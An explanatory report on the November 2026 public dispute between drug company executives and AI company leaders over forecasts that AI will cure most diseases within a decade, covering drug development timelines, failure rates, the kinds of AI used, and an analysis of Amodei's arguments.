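# The November 2026 dispute between drugmakers and AI executives over whether AI will cure disease

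## How a drug reaches patients and where AI is used

In November 2026 the leaders of several large drug companies publicly rejected the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) will cure most diseases within about a decade. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" by then. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called such forecasts "complete BS", according to Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*

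Much of the dispute is about the process that takes a drug from an idea about a disease to a prescription. The process is slow, and most candidate drugs never complete it.

### From a target to a drug candidate

Suppose a company wants a drug for Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that destroys nerve cells in the brain. It first needs a target, meaning the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug will act on. Huntington's has an obvious target, because a fault in the gene for a single protein, huntingtin, causes the disease. The choice is less clear for Alzheimer's and depression, where it depends on an unproven theory of how the disease works.

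Chemists then look for a molecule that attaches to the target and changes what it does. They test large collections of compounds, keep the few that show some activity, and alter those piece by piece until one is strong enough, lasts long enough in the body and reaches the right tissue. A Huntington's drug must also get past the blood-brain barrier, which keeps most substances in the bloodstream out of the brain. The molecule the company picks for development is called the drug candidate.

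Before testing the candidate in people, the company tests it for harm and effect in cell cultures and animals. If the results look good, the company files an Investigational New Drug application with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as *Exploring regulatory flexibility to create novel incentives to optimize drug discovery* describes. Human trials can start once the agency clears the application. The work up to this point makes up the discovery stage. *Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a report for the US Department of Health and Human Services, puts the stage's average length at 31.2 months. That figure largely leaves out the academic research that first ties a protein to a disease, which can take decades.

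### Human trials

Phase 1 tests safety and dose in a small group, typically 20 to 80 people and often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 moves to patients, usually 100 to 300, and looks for the first evidence that the drug helps them. Companies often split this phase in two. *Trained Immunity*, a review of drug development in one area of immunology, places the first proof of a clinical effect in Phase 2a and the choice of dose in Phase 2b. Phase 3 aims to confirm the effect in large trials, commonly against existing treatments. Sertkaya and Berger found an average of 630 patients per Phase 3 trial, and between two and three such trials per application to sell a drug.

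As *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains, Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, whereas Phase 2 tests the idea behind the target. This difference matters for any claim about AI. The Huntington's candidate could be safe, enter the brain and lower the level of huntingtin as its designers intended, and patients could still decline at the same rate as before. That would mean the theory of the disease, or at least of how to treat it, had failed.

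### What the FDA decides

A company with good Phase 3 results submits a New Drug Application containing all its evidence, or an equivalent application with a different name for biological products such as antibodies. FDA reviewers judge whether the trials show that the drug works for the stated use, whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and whether the company can manufacture it to a consistent standard. They also decide what the label may say. If the FDA approves the drug, the company may sell it for that use.

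A drug can win approval without curing a disease. A cure removes a disease from a patient for good, but a Huntington's drug that only slowed the decline could be approved. The agency doesn't apply a lower standard to a molecule because a computer proposed it.

The FDA traditionally asked for evidence from two convincing trials, but in February 2026 it made one trial the default, according to AJMC's *Drug Development-to-Reimbursement Timelines Show Little Progress Over a Decade* (2026). Review takes 16.2 months on average in Sertkaya and Berger's figures, which include the time companies spend answering the agency's questions. It ranges from 9.6 months for cancer drugs to 31.7 months for pain and anaesthesia drugs.

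### How long it takes and how many candidates fail

The table sets Sertkaya and Berger's averages, which draw on older studies and FDA data, beside more recent pass rates from the data company Citeline, in Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

| Stage | Main question | Average length (Sertkaya and Berger) | Share that passes (Sertkaya and Berger) | Share that passes, 2014–2023 (Norstella) |
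|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery stage | Is there a molecule worth trying in people? | 31.2 months | 68% | no figure |
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 27.8 months | 60.2% | 47% |
| Phase 2 | Does it show an effect in patients? | 34.0 months | 35.9% | 28% |
| Phase 3 | Does the effect hold up in large trials? | 38.0 months | 65.5% | 55% |
| FDA review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 16.2 months | 88.3% | 92% |

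The phases overlap, so adding up their lengths overstates the total time. A company typically starts Phase 2 about 16.6 months after starting Phase 1, while some Phase 1 work is still going on. Accounting for overlap in the later phases too gives roughly 86 months, or a little over seven years, from the first human trial to the FDA's decision.

Other sources report longer times. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drugmakers, reports a median of ten years for clinical development in 2025. Brian O'Dwyer, an IQVIA executive, puts the 2024 figure at 8.9 years in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). He attributes much of the delay to gaps between trials and to patient recruitment, which took 16.3 months in 2025. An independent study in *JAMA Health Forum*, summarised by AJMC, followed 519 drugs that the FDA approved between 2014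 and 2024. It found a median of 9.3 years from the first human trial to insurance coverage, a slightly later endpoint, and 7.9 years for cancer drugs. Seven to ten years is therefore a fair range for the human part of the process, on top of about two and a half years for discovery.

Most drug candidates that enter clinical trials are never approved. Of every 1,000 that enter Phase 1, Norstella's rates would leave 470 for Phase 2, about 130 for Phase 3 and 67 for the market. The success rate, meaning the share of candidates entering Phase 1 that eventually win approval, is therefore 6.7%. Sertkaya and Berger's rates give about 12.5%. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) pooled 25 publications going back to 1963 and found a success rate of about 9% in the 2010s, close to the rate in the 1960s. One in ten is a reasonable rough figure, but it depends on the database used.

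Phase 2 has the lowest pass rate in both columns of the table, but Phase 1 removes more candidates because more enter it. According to Norstella, the share of candidates that pass Phase 1 fell from more than 75% in 2006–08 to less than 40% in the latest figures. This is partly because companies now look for early signs of an effect and drop weak candidates before paying for a bigger trial. To do this, they use surrogate endpoints, which are measurements such as tumour size that stand in for the outcome patients care about. A low Phase 1 pass rate can therefore reflect good decisions to stop early as well as poor candidates.

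The rate can also vary by company. Filipova and colleagues note that AstraZeneca was one outlier in their recent data. Of 102 candidates it tested between 2012 and 2016, 78.3% failed, so its success rate was about twice the norm.

The later a drug fails, the more money its developer loses. Sertkaya and Berger estimate that Phase 3 costs about $89 million per drug, against $7 million for Phase 1, in 2018 dollars. But the discovery stage accounts for 40% of the expected cost of a new drug once they include the discovery of failed candidates and the cost of having money tied up for years before any sales.

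### Why candidates fail

Drugs usually fail in human trials because they don't work well enough or because they do harm. Filipova and colleagues collected 36 sets of data on these failures and attributed about 77% of them to biology, mostly lack of effect and poor safety. They attributed the rest to commercial, strategic or undisclosed reasons. Several of them belong to groups that campaign against animal testing or sell alternatives to it, and a high share of biological failures helps their argument that animal tests poorly predict how drugs affect people. But the data come from other researchers' publications, and the share is between 70% and 84% in every decade they cover.

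Some evidence points the other way. A press release from Epistemic AI (2026), a company that sells AI analysis of trials, lists strategic business decisions as the leading reason Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials end early. Both findings could be true. A trial that runs its full course and finds no benefit has failed without ending early, so it wouldn't appear in a count of terminations. A company may also cite a "business decision" when it drops a drug whose early results looked mediocre.

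Either way, these losses come after discovery, when the company has already chosen its target and molecule. If Phase 2 shows that the target was wrong, adjusting the trial can't fix the problem, and the team has to start over.

### The kinds of AI involved

"AI" in this dispute covers several quite different tools.

Structure prediction estimates the shape of a protein, a chain of amino acids whose folded shape largely determines what it does and where a drug could attach. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, takes in the order of the amino acids and compares it with related sequences from other species, because positions that change together during evolution are often close together in the folded protein. It then predicts the location of the atoms in three dimensions and gives a confidence score for each part. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million structures. A later version, AlphaFold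 3, also accepts other molecules, including possible drugs, and predicts how they fit against the protein. Chemists use these structures in the discovery stage to look for a pocket that a drug might fill. Fortune (2026) reported that Isomorphic Labs, a Google offshoot, has partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis to work on proteins that have long been hard to target with drugs, including some in pancreatic and lung cancer.

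In generative design, a model that has learned from known molecules proposes new ones to fit a list of requirements, such as attaching to a given protein and being able to enter the brain. The method isn't limited to compounds that already exist. Other programs then rank the proposals, and chemists make the most promising ones in the laboratory. Novartis did this for Huntington's disease in late 2025, generating 15 million possible compounds on a computer and making roughly 60 of them, according to The Next Web's *AI can screen 15 million molecules in a day* (2026). Pfizer has its own generative model, FLOWR. Generative design is also part of the discovery stage, after researchers choose a target and before animal tests.

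Models trained on cell and patient data deal more with the biology of the disease than with the chemistry of the drug. They learn from microscope images, DNA sequences, medical histories or records of which genes are active in a cell. Such a model might predict how a nerve cell will change if researchers switch off a certain gene, or which patients have the form of a disease that a drug is meant to treat. Researchers use these models mainly at the start, to choose a target, but can also use them during trials. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) singles out one late-stage use, a Phase 3 trial by Moderna and Merck in which AI selects targets in each cancer patient's own tumour for a treatment that includes an existing medicine.

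Language-model agents are the most general of these tools. They are built on the same technology as chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and have access to software and databases, so they can carry out tasks with many steps. For the Huntington's project, an agent could read the published papers on huntingtin, suggest an experiment to decide between two explanations, write the code to analyse the results and draft a report. Much of drug development is reading and writing, so agents and simpler language models can be used at any stage. Chris Boshoff, Pfizer's chief scientific officer, has said that the company uses AI to draft documents and to summarise thousands of safety reports from the 140 countries where it sells drugs, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), citing an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

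Amodei and Demis Hassabis make similarly optimistic forecasts, but their companies are best known for tools that do very different jobs. Amodei's company makes language models. Hassabis, who has also spoken of curing all disease within a decade, runs the laboratory that built AlphaFold.

AI is also used to run trials. O'Dwyer lists setting up studies, finding and enrolling patients, and handling data. *How AI is changing the pharmaceutical industry* (Nordqvist, 2026) summarises a review in *Nature Reviews Bioengineering* that adds deciding whether a treatment deserves further testing, and recommends validation and human oversight of the tools. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor at NaviMed Capital, told Primack and Rychlewski that he expects AI to take over statistics and the writing of FDA submissions. He doubts that it will do much to help open hundreds of trial sites around the world and fill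 them with patients.

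## What drugmakers and AI executives said in November 2026

The dispute reached a large audience on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic released a video for investors in which Amodei predicted the end of four major diseases. Several drug executives had already objected to a similar forecast he made in September. Five executives, three of them chief executives, made the best-known objections in November.

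### The first objections

In early November the *Wall Street Journal* reported that senior people at three drug companies were playing down the idea that AI would cure disease. A Chinese summary of the report published on 5 November, 东方财富网's *龙头药企高管集体为“AI治愈疾病”叙事降温* (2026), includes a short statement from each of them.

Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex, said it was wrong to claim that AI will cure 90% of human diseases. He said about 50 AI companies had once analysed some 10,000 compounds for Vertex without producing a usable drug. Pascal Soriot, chief executive of AstraZeneca, said that disease and biology are complex and that it might be a little early to say AI will cure cancer. George Yancopoulos, president and chief scientific officer of Regeneron, said that AI would not miraculously appear and tell researchers what to do, and that it would not turn 15 years into five.

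According to 金融界's *Vertex执行董事长称AI在5至10年内治愈大多数人类疾病是胡说* (2026), Leiden said "complete BS" in response to Amodei's statement in September that curing most human diseases within five to ten years was actually possible. The article is a weak source, since it carries a notice that AI generated it from other parties' data, but the dates support its account. It came out on 5 November, five days before Anthropic's video, so Leiden can't have been replying to the video. Shrivastav, writing on 11 November, quotes the video first and Leiden further down, so a reader could easily think he was.

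The two Chinese accounts also leave some doubt about how much Leiden was denying. In 东方财富网's version, he rejects a claim about what AI will do in the future, with no deadline. In 金融界's version, the claim is about the next five to ten years. Doubts about a ten-year deadline are much easier to defend than doubts about what AI will ever do. 金融界 also reports him saying that AI doesn't work on its own, and that companies claiming otherwise were wrong, at least in Vertex's experience with them.

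Anthropic published biology research of its own on 5 November, Beijing time. According to 金融界, researchers working with the company's model Claude built vaults, which are large hollow protein particles, in prokaryotic cells (simple cells such as bacteria) and determined their structure. Claude also helped cut the time needed to purify the particles from about three days to 90 minutes. But knowing a structure doesn't always reveal its function. Scientists first found vaults in 1986 and still haven't confirmed what they do in the body.

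### The investor video

Anthropic began marketing its shares on 10 November, ahead of its stock-market listing. In a roadshow video for prospective investors, Amodei said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", according to Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*. He added that "if we do this right" the result could be an "age of miracles".

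This prediction was stronger than his September one, in which he had called curing most diseases possible. Now he said that four named diseases "will be" gone, though he still said "I think". He was also predicting more than cures, because a disease becomes a relic of the past only when hardly anyone has it. For cancer, that would mean preventing most cases or getting a cure to nearly every patient in the world, on top of inventing the cure.

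Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Amodei, had been more careful in their letter to investors. They wrote that AI would greatly speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia", as Constantin quotes it. The diseases they list include rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. Because they wrote "potentially", a reader could accept their claim about cures and still think the video's forecast absurd.

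Most people probably saw the video as a short clip. One user posted it on X on the evening of 10 November, with a caption saying that the four diseases "will be cured in less than 10 years". *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) reproduced the post two days later, when it had 2.45 million views. Many of the critics therefore saw a caption about cures above a clip in which Amodei had used a different phrase.

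Eric Topol, a cardiologist and prominent medical researcher, replied to that post the same night. He wrote that "curing all these diseases in the next 10 years is impossible" but added that he was very optimistic about what AI would do for health. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, also called the timetable impossible, according to Constantin, though he left heart disease off his list. Nicolas Kirchuk, who introduced himself as the chief executive of a cancer company, replied that a drug entering trials now would reach patients in the 2030s. He thought it realistic to turn advanced cancer into a chronic condition that people live with, as many do with HIV, which would mean treating the disease rather than curing it.

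The most senior drugmaker to answer was David Ricks, chairman and chief executive of Eli Lilly. The journalist Meg Tirrell had posted Amodei's sentence on X and asked "bio folks" for their opinion. Ricks replied on 11 November that what Amodei described would be "amazing" but that he thought it "not likely". His reasons were that the "map of biology is still largely a blank page" and that "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent", meaning the part of a project that takes longest and so determines when it finishes. Randomized proof is evidence from trials that assign patients by chance to the new drug or to a comparison group, so that any difference between the groups is likely to come from the drug.

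Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, reprinted the full reply in a post that otherwise attacks Amodei. *礼来CEO回应“AI十年内攻克癌症* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, confirms the substance of the reply and dates it 12 November, presumably because of the time difference. Ricks had already expressed doubts in March, when he described AI as "not particularly good" at solving problems in biology or chemistry, according to Angelo's *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (2026).

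### The listing-day speech and the Novartis interview

Amodei returned to the subject on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He complained that progress against many diseases was too slow and that turning a good idea into a therapy could take decades, according to 赵 (2026) in *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期 称对缩短新药研发周期过于乐观*. He believed that sufficiently powerful AI, working with people, could let science and medicine make a century's progress in ten years.

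That is a huge claim, but it differs from the one he made in the video. The past hundred years of medicine produced antibiotics, most of today's vaccines and nearly all cancer drugs, yet all four diseases Amodei named are still common. Another century's worth of progress might eliminate all of them, or only some. In the speech, he also made his claim conditional on how capable AI becomes, which he did not do in the video.

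赵 and קאהאן (2026), in the Israeli report *מנכ"ל ענקית התרופות מצנן את ההתלהבות*, both cover the speech. Neither describes Amodei answering a drugmaker by name or addressing the objections to his timetable. Both also cite Hassabis, but only for his 2025 forecast about curing all disease.

The last of the five executives, Vas Narasimhan, is chief executive of the Swiss drugmaker Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI十年內治癒癌症太樂觀* (2026) dates his arrival at Anthropic to April 2026 and his interview with the *Financial Times* to 23 November. In that interview he disagreed with predictions that AI will cure cancer in five to ten years, which put him at odds with Anthropic's chief executive.

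Narasimhan gave the fullest argument of the five. 赵 reports that Narasimhan thinks technology companies approach disease as an engineering problem, while doctors and drugmakers know how little anyone understands about the body. Novartis estimates that science understands perhaps 5% of what happens in it. He thinks AI models learn and predict so well in programming and language because people understand those fields far better. He said he differs from the AI companies only on how long it will take to fill this gap in knowledge.

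He also said that AI could speed up development a great deal if researchers persuaded regulators that they can predict a drug's behaviour in people with high confidence, because regulators might then ask for less testing. For the period under discussion, though, he saw no way around testing compounds in animals and then in humans.

Reports of the interview differ in tone. קאהאן writes that Narasimhan rejected the optimistic forecasts outright, whereas Stenlund (2026), in the Swedish account *Novartis vd*, reports him as saying that AI will probably not cure cancer in that time. The milder version fits better with the rest of the interview, in which he told the newspaper that the real effect of AI would probably fall between the hopes of the AI companies and the scepticism of his own industry.

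In early December, Pfizer's Boshoff told *MIT Technology Review* that "this isn't solved in a day by AI", according to Newsroom America. He described the technology as "creeping into everything we are doing every day". He said that Pfizer wants to double the number of promising drugs it can successfully test in late-stage trials, and that AI is already helping with that, but gradually.

### Three kinds of objection

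Most of the five executives' reasons were that scientists know too little biology, that proof in humans takes years, or that AI has achieved little in drug development so far.

| Speaker | Too little known about biology | Human proof takes years | Thin record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Leiden, executive chairman, Vertex | – | – | About 50 AI companies produced no usable drug |
| Pascal Soriot, chief executive, AstraZeneca | Disease and biology are complex | – | – |
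| George Yancopoulos, president and chief scientific officer, Regeneron | AI won't simply tell researchers what to do | AI won't turn 15 years into five | – |
| David Ricks, chairman and chief executive, Eli Lilly | The map is "largely a blank page" | Randomized proof is the slowest part | – |
| Vas Narasimhan, chief executive, Novartis | Science understands about 5% of the body's processes | Animal and human tests remain necessary | – |

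Yancopoulos's position is the hardest to classify because it is unclear from the published summary which part of the process he thinks AI can't shorten. His 15-year figure must cover more than human trials, which usually take seven to ten years.

The argument about time is the easiest to check. Amodei's deadline falls before November 2036. If the human part of development takes seven to ten years, a drug approved by then has to enter its first human trial by late 2029 at the latest, and possibly right away. Novartis estimates that the work before human trials takes about four years on average, which is longer than Sertkaya and Berger's estimate. At that pace, a company with no drug candidate would have had to start by late 2025. If AI made discovery instantaneous, the company would save those four years, but the trials would take as long as before and most candidates would still fail in them.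 For the forecast to come true through new drugs, trials would have to become much shorter, or the drugs would have to be in testing already.

The argument about biology is less precise. Rich Law, one of the people whose replies Marcus reprinted, wrote that data exist for less than 1% of biology, and Narasimhan spoke of 5% understood. Those figures measure different things, and neither comes with an explanation of how it was calculated. No one has a complete list of the body's processes to take a percentage of, so both numbers are best read as "very little". The executives' point is still persuasive without the numbers, because a company that doesn't know why a disease develops may well choose the wrong target.

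Narasimhan's remark about regulators connects these two arguments. Trials are long partly because no one can predict what a drug will do in a person. Better knowledge of biology would allow better predictions, and if those proved reliable, regulators could accept smaller or shorter trials. An optimist can answer both objections by arguing that AI will supply this knowledge quickly. But the steps have to happen in order, which makes a ten-year deadline harder to meet. Researchers first need the knowledge, then enough correct predictions to convince regulators, and only then can trials become faster.

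Only Leiden argued from AI's record, and he relied on his own company's experience. The better-known argument, that the FDA has never approved a drug designed entirely by AI, is easy to misattribute to him because 金融界 makes the claim itself directly after quoting him. Journalists made similar points before and afterwards. Transformer, a publication about AI, noted in August that no AI-discovered drug had reached the market, or at least none labelled as such. *MIT Technology Review* added in December that the technology industry has never built a successful drug company, according to Newsroom America, and that Isomorphic Labs, the Google offshoot, has not yet begun a human trial.

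Amodei has conceded part of this. In August, according to Transformer, he acknowledged that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises and accepted that this was their own fault. He still made his forecasts in September and November, so he evidently doesn't consider the record so far much of a guide to the next ten years.

### What both sides accept

None of the critics called AI useless. Ricks wrote that he was excited about its use in his industry and expected progress to be "steady and incremental". Stenlund reports that Novartis uses AI in several parts of drug development and has seen the largest benefit in the work before human trials. According to 金融界, Leiden complained that AI fails when it works alone, which doesn't rule out AI helping skilled chemists. Soriot's and Yancopoulos's views are the least clear, because the summary of the *Wall Street Journal* report gives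 only a sentence or two from each and neither mentions everyday use.

Anthropic also makes some claims that few drugmakers would dispute. According to Constantin, the co-founders wrote in their letter that the company's work can cut the time it takes to write clinical trial reports "from months to minutes". Boshoff says much the same about drafting documents at Pfizer. Faster reports let a drugmaker apply to the FDA sooner, but trial patients still have to take the drug and be followed for as long as before.

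The disagreement is about how much AI will change, and when. Narasimhan expects it to cut the average time to develop a drug from 12 years to eight by the mid-2030s. A cut of a third would be remarkable in an industry where that time has barely changed. But a project started in 2036 at the new pace would not produce a drug until about 2044, around eight years after Amodei expects cancer to be a thing of the past.

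## The case for curing most diseases within a decade

Amodei gave the reasons for his forecast in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that very capable AI would let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of normal progress in five to ten years. The essay makes a better case than the November video because readers can follow the argument step by step and see where it might fail.

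### What the forecasters predict

Besides curing or controlling a disease, medicine can prevent people from getting it or eradicate it worldwide. Amodei hopes today's children will grow up to think of all disease the way adults now think of scurvy, smallpox or bubonic plague, but medicine has dealt with those three in different ways. Vitamin C both prevents and cures scurvy. Vaccination eradicated smallpox before doctors had any cure for it. Antibiotics cure most cases of plague, but people still catch it every year.

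"Most diseases" is a loose phrase too. If each disease counts equally, most are rare. Researchers have described about 7,000 rare diseases, and the great majority have no approved treatment. Curing half of them in ten years would take about 350 cures a year, but the FDA typically approves only about 50 new drugs a year. A gene-editing method adaptable from one inherited disease to the next might narrow that gap. Counting by deaths gives a shorter list of diseases that are harder to cure. According to OpenAI's April 2026 paper *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures*, 74% of deaths worldwide come from cancer, heart disease, stroke, diabetes and other noncommunicable diseases.

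Amodei's essay had different goals for the four diseases he later named in the video, as EconoTimes noted in *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026). He made no such distinctions in the video. According to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, the essay's predictions included the elimination of most cancers and the prevention and treatment of nearly all infectious and inherited diseases. For Alzheimer's the goal was prevention, according to Shimabukuro's ChatGPT-assisted summary of the essay (2026). For heart disease it was better treatment, and for most mental illness it was much better treatment "or even cure".

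The essay's five to ten years begin only once "powerful AI" exists, by which Amodei means a system that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields and can run as millions of copies at once, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, which would make the earliest window 2031 to 2036, but that it could also take much longer. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published before his statements of August and September 2026, he wrote that powerful AI was likely if the current trend held for another year or two. That would move the window to roughly 2032 to 2038.

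By late August, Amodei seemed to be counting his timeline from the present. The News International's *Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026) describes a post in which he predicted that AI could help cure most human diseases within five to ten years. He repeated the forecast on 23 September, while sharing news of a biological discovery by Claude. Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI "could help cure" diseases. 界面新闻's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病* (2026), a summary in Chinese, reports that he thought the goal was possible, however unlikely it sounded, if researchers used AI at every stage of biomedical research and development.

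The claim that AI "could help cure" disease is a weak one. Drugmakers already use AI in much of their work, so it will have helped with almost any cure that arrives in the 2030s. Eric Kelsic, chief executive of the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer that AI will not cure cancer but will "absolutely" be a critical part of how people do.

Hassabis's prediction covered more diseases than Amodei's. In an April 2025 interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, he said that the end of disease was within reach, maybe within the next decade or so. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Inside Big Pharma and VC’s big bet on AI* that Hassabis's working goals are to build a "virtual cell", a simulation that predicts what a drug will do before anyone takes it, and a process that produces "dozens of drugs each year". That output from one company would rival the whole industry's current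 annual approvals. But even 50 drugs a year would make only 500 in a decade, far too few to cure every disease unless many of them worked against several diseases.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made the most modest prediction. He wrote in September 2025 that "maybe with 10GW of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer", meaning data centres that draw ten gigawatts of electricity. Transformer replies that the world's AI data centres already draw an estimated 30 gigawatts while more than 188,000 people die of cancer every week. The comparison is a little unfair because most of that capacity is used for other work, but Altman's sentence doesn't explain how more computing would lead to a cure.

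| Forecast | Diseases | Result | Confidence | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, essay, October 2024 | Most | Cure, prevention or better treatment, depending on the disease | A guess that "could very easily be wrong" | 5–10 years after powerful AI arrives |
| Hassabis, interview, April 2025 | All | An end to disease | "Maybe" | About a decade |
| Altman, blog post, September 2025 | Cancer | Knowing how to cure it | "Maybe" | None |
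| Amodei, statement, September 2026 | Most | Cure, with AI's help | Possible, if researchers use AI at every stage | 5–10 years |

In his August posts, Amodei admitted that AI companies had yet to keep their promises. He wrote that saying AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and that most people thought it deceptive, as Transformer quotes him. He thought that only "actually curing cancer" would change their minds.

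### How a century of progress could fit into ten years

The essay's argument starts with Amodei's estimate that about one major discovery a year has driven more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools that let scientists measure living things or change them precisely. One example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a way of cutting DNA at a chosen place.

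He argues that the supply of talented researchers limits how often such discoveries happen. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have been made much earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took about 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects often began as cheap side projects, so money can't have been the main constraint.

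Powerful AI would add a huge number of researchers. Amodei stresses that each would be a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, invents methods and directs laboratory robots or human staff, not software that analyses data for biologists. Because many discoveries don't depend on one another, these AI biologists could work on them at the same time. He guesses that discoveries would come at least ten times as fast. At ten a year instead of one, biology would make as many in five to ten years as it otherwise would in 50 to 100.

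The evidence that talent is the limit is weaker than it looks because it comes from successes seen in hindsight. Researchers worked out what CRISPR does for bacteria in the mid-2000s by matching stretches of its DNA to the DNA of known viruses, which was possible only because databases of viral DNA had grown large enough. At least part of the 25-year delay was therefore a wait for data that even a cleverer scientist in 1990 could not have avoided.

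Anthropic is now testing the idea itself. In February 2026 it announced partnerships with two research institutes (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute*). In the spring it formed its own biology group to see whether general AI models can speed up discoveries of this kind. The group's first major result was the one Amodei announced in September. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude, with only high-level direction from scientists, found a previously unknown set of enzymes beside a repeating DNA pattern that resembles CRISPR's. The researchers had about 950 AI agents search a huge DNA database (Bassi, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*).

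Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do or whether they are useful, and Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the announcement met with criticism. The finding is at the stage CRISPR had reached in the 1980s, when scientists had noticed an odd pattern but couldn't explain it. It supports Amodei's view that AI can make such discoveries quickly, but his argument also needs AI to shorten the 25 years that followed for CRISPR, which has only begun to be tested.

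Even a useful discovery takes a long time to become a medicine. Scientists showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at chosen sites, and the first CRISPR therapy won FDA approval 11 years later, in late 2023, according to OpenAI. That therapy was for sickle cell disease, one of the easier diseases to start with because it has a well-understood cause in a single gene. In early 2025, however, a team developed a personalised CRISPR therapy for a single baby in six months. The technical work can therefore go much faster, at least when doctors are treating one very ill child and don't have to prove that the therapy works in hundreds of people.

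A bigger problem for the argument is that biology's tools have improved enormously without producing more drugs for the money. OpenAI cites a billion-fold improvement in DNA sequencing and an 800-fold improvement in a technique for making large numbers of compounds. Yet the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950. Researchers call this trend Eroom's law, reversing the name of Moore's law, the rule about steady progress in computer chips. If the big discoveries were the main limit and "everything else" mostly followed from them, as Amodei writes, the number of drugs per dollar should have risen.

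OpenAI blames the decline partly on specialisation. Scientists now have to learn so much that they can hardly follow neighbouring fields, and an AI trained on all those fields could make the connections they miss. This is a plausible way for AI to help, and it fits Amodei's CRISPR example. But OpenAI also describes clinical trials as "the real bottleneck", and it cites an estimate that AI tools could shorten them by a little over 20%.

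Suppose a new treatment takes 20 years, ten for the discoveries behind it and ten for everything afterwards. If AI makes the discoveries ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the treatment takes 11 years, so the whole process is less than twice as fast. Working on many treatments at once would produce more of them after 11 years, but none any sooner. To achieve a century of medical progress in a decade, AI has to speed up the work after discovery as well.

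### Slow experiments and missing data

Amodei admits most of this. He rejects the idea that superintelligent machines would solve everything within days, and writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and human studies can take decades. Some experiments also have to be done in sequence. He is therefore very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, though he is open to the idea that it could deliver 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years.

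He also concedes that biologists have plenty of measurements but few that isolate one cause from the thousands of other things going on in a cell. He expects AI to loosen this limit over time by inventing better instruments and replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells. The essay doesn't estimate how long this would take, and a slow start of even three years would use up much of a five-to-ten-year deadline.

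Fidji Simo, a former head of applications at OpenAI who still advises the company part-time, thinks data is the larger problem in many areas of medicine. In a reply to Amodei's August posts, she wrote that she "disagrees with Dario on most things" but that his point about delivering real breakthroughs was "spot on", according to Benzinga's *ChronicleBio Cofounder Fidji Simo Says AI Could Transform Disease Treatment*. She thinks people assume smarter models will lead directly to cures and forget what has to exist in between. She is hopeful about cancer because decades of funding have produced large collections of genetic data, tissue images and patient outcomes. Much of that data doesn't exist yet for complex chronic diseases.

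Simo has a commercial reason to say so, since her company, ChronicleBio, is building that kind of data collection. Her argument still holds up, because a smarter model can identify the missing measurements, but someone then has to follow patients for years to get them. She believes that AI could eventually cure all diseases, but warns that the best models may arrive well before the data they need.

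### Why better drugs might need smaller trials

Amodei responds that clinical trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, he writes, so companies need huge trials to show that it does more good than harm. Testing a drug with a large, obvious benefit would require far fewer patients.

The statistics support him. In a standard trial that compares average results in two groups, each group needs roughly 21 patients divided by the square of the drug's effect. The effect is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread between patients. A weak drug with an effect of 0.2 needs about 525 patients per group, while a drug three times as strong needs about 58.

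But a stronger effect doesn't reduce the number of patients needed to check for rare harms. To be 95% confident that a side effect affects fewer than one patient in 1,000, a company has to treat about 3,000 people without seeing a case. A smaller trial also doesn't always finish sooner. If doctors need to know whether patients are alive after five years, a trial of 58 patients takes as long as one of 525.

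Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says were approved in nine months and should have taken about two. The vaccines worked extremely well, but Pfizer's main trial still enrolled more than 43,000 people. The trial produced a result quickly because the virus was spreading so fast that 170 participants caught the disease within a few months, all but eight of them in the placebo group. Trials for heart disease and Alzheimer's don't produce results that quickly.

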